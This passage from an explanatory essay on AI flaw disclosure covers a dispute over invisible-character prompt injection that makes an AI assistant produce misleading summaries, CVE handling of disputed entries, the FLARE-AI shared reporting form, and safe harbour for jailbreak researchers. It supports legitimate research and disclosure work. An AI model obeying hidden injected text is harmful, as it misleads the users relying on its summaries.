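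That last point weakens Google's position. Removing invisible characters is an easy way to stop attackers from hiding text like this, though it wouldn't cure prompt injection. The main drawback would be losing a few legitimate uses, such as the emoji for the flags of Scotland and Wales, but a filter could allow those. Google can reasonably refuse to pay for a report that shows only a misleading summary, since its bounty rewards reports of harmful actions. But FireTail has the better argument on whether Google should fix the problem. Once Google had refused to do so, FireTail had no fix to wait for, and it published its findings.

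Researchers who disagree with a vendor's decision can challenge it through the CVE Program, and an entry can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. In October 2025, the CVE Board discussed how to handle permanently disputed entries. Some participants suggested letting a group with several perspectives make the final decision. Others preferred to keep showing both sides, so that readers could judge the risk to their own systems. Showing both sides seems better suited to prompt injection, because an injection that is harmless in one company's assistant may be dangerous in another's.

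### One report for many developers

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a shared reporting form for AI flaws. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

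The FLARE-AI form first asks what kind of flaw the reporter has found, then shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory. The form also asks for details that developers say they need, such as the model's version and whether the reporter reached it through a website or another company's product. The finished report is in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The reporter can download it or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once, which would save a lot of work for someone whose attack affects nine models.

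The reporting system that Longpre and colleagues propose shows early signs of adoption. They developed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, MITRE and the CERT Coordination Center, among others, and they describe the destinations in the form as real commitments. But they released an early demonstration with the paper, and they don't report how many flaws people have submitted through it or how many of those developers have fixed. A shared form can't make a developer act on a report or determine who gets paid for it. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would go further by grading reports and paying for them.

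### Legal protection for researchers

An earlier paper by Longpre and other colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), called for shared reports and legal protection for researchers. Testing a jailbreak requires asking a model for forbidden things, which usually breaks the vendor's terms of use and can look exactly like misuse. The vendor might close the researcher's account or even sue. The legal protection, called a safe harbour, is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the vendor's rules for testing.

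Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18 percent of those that didn't. Companies with detailed policies are more likely to include both the promise and a mention of AI, so the difference doesn't show that vendors added the promise because of AI. A researcher who tests 20 products may have this promise from only some of the vendors.

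A vendor's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors. In many countries, possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, whatever the reason. A researcher who finds that a model will produce them could break the law by saving the evidence. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database included guidance on this. FLARE-AI now does too.
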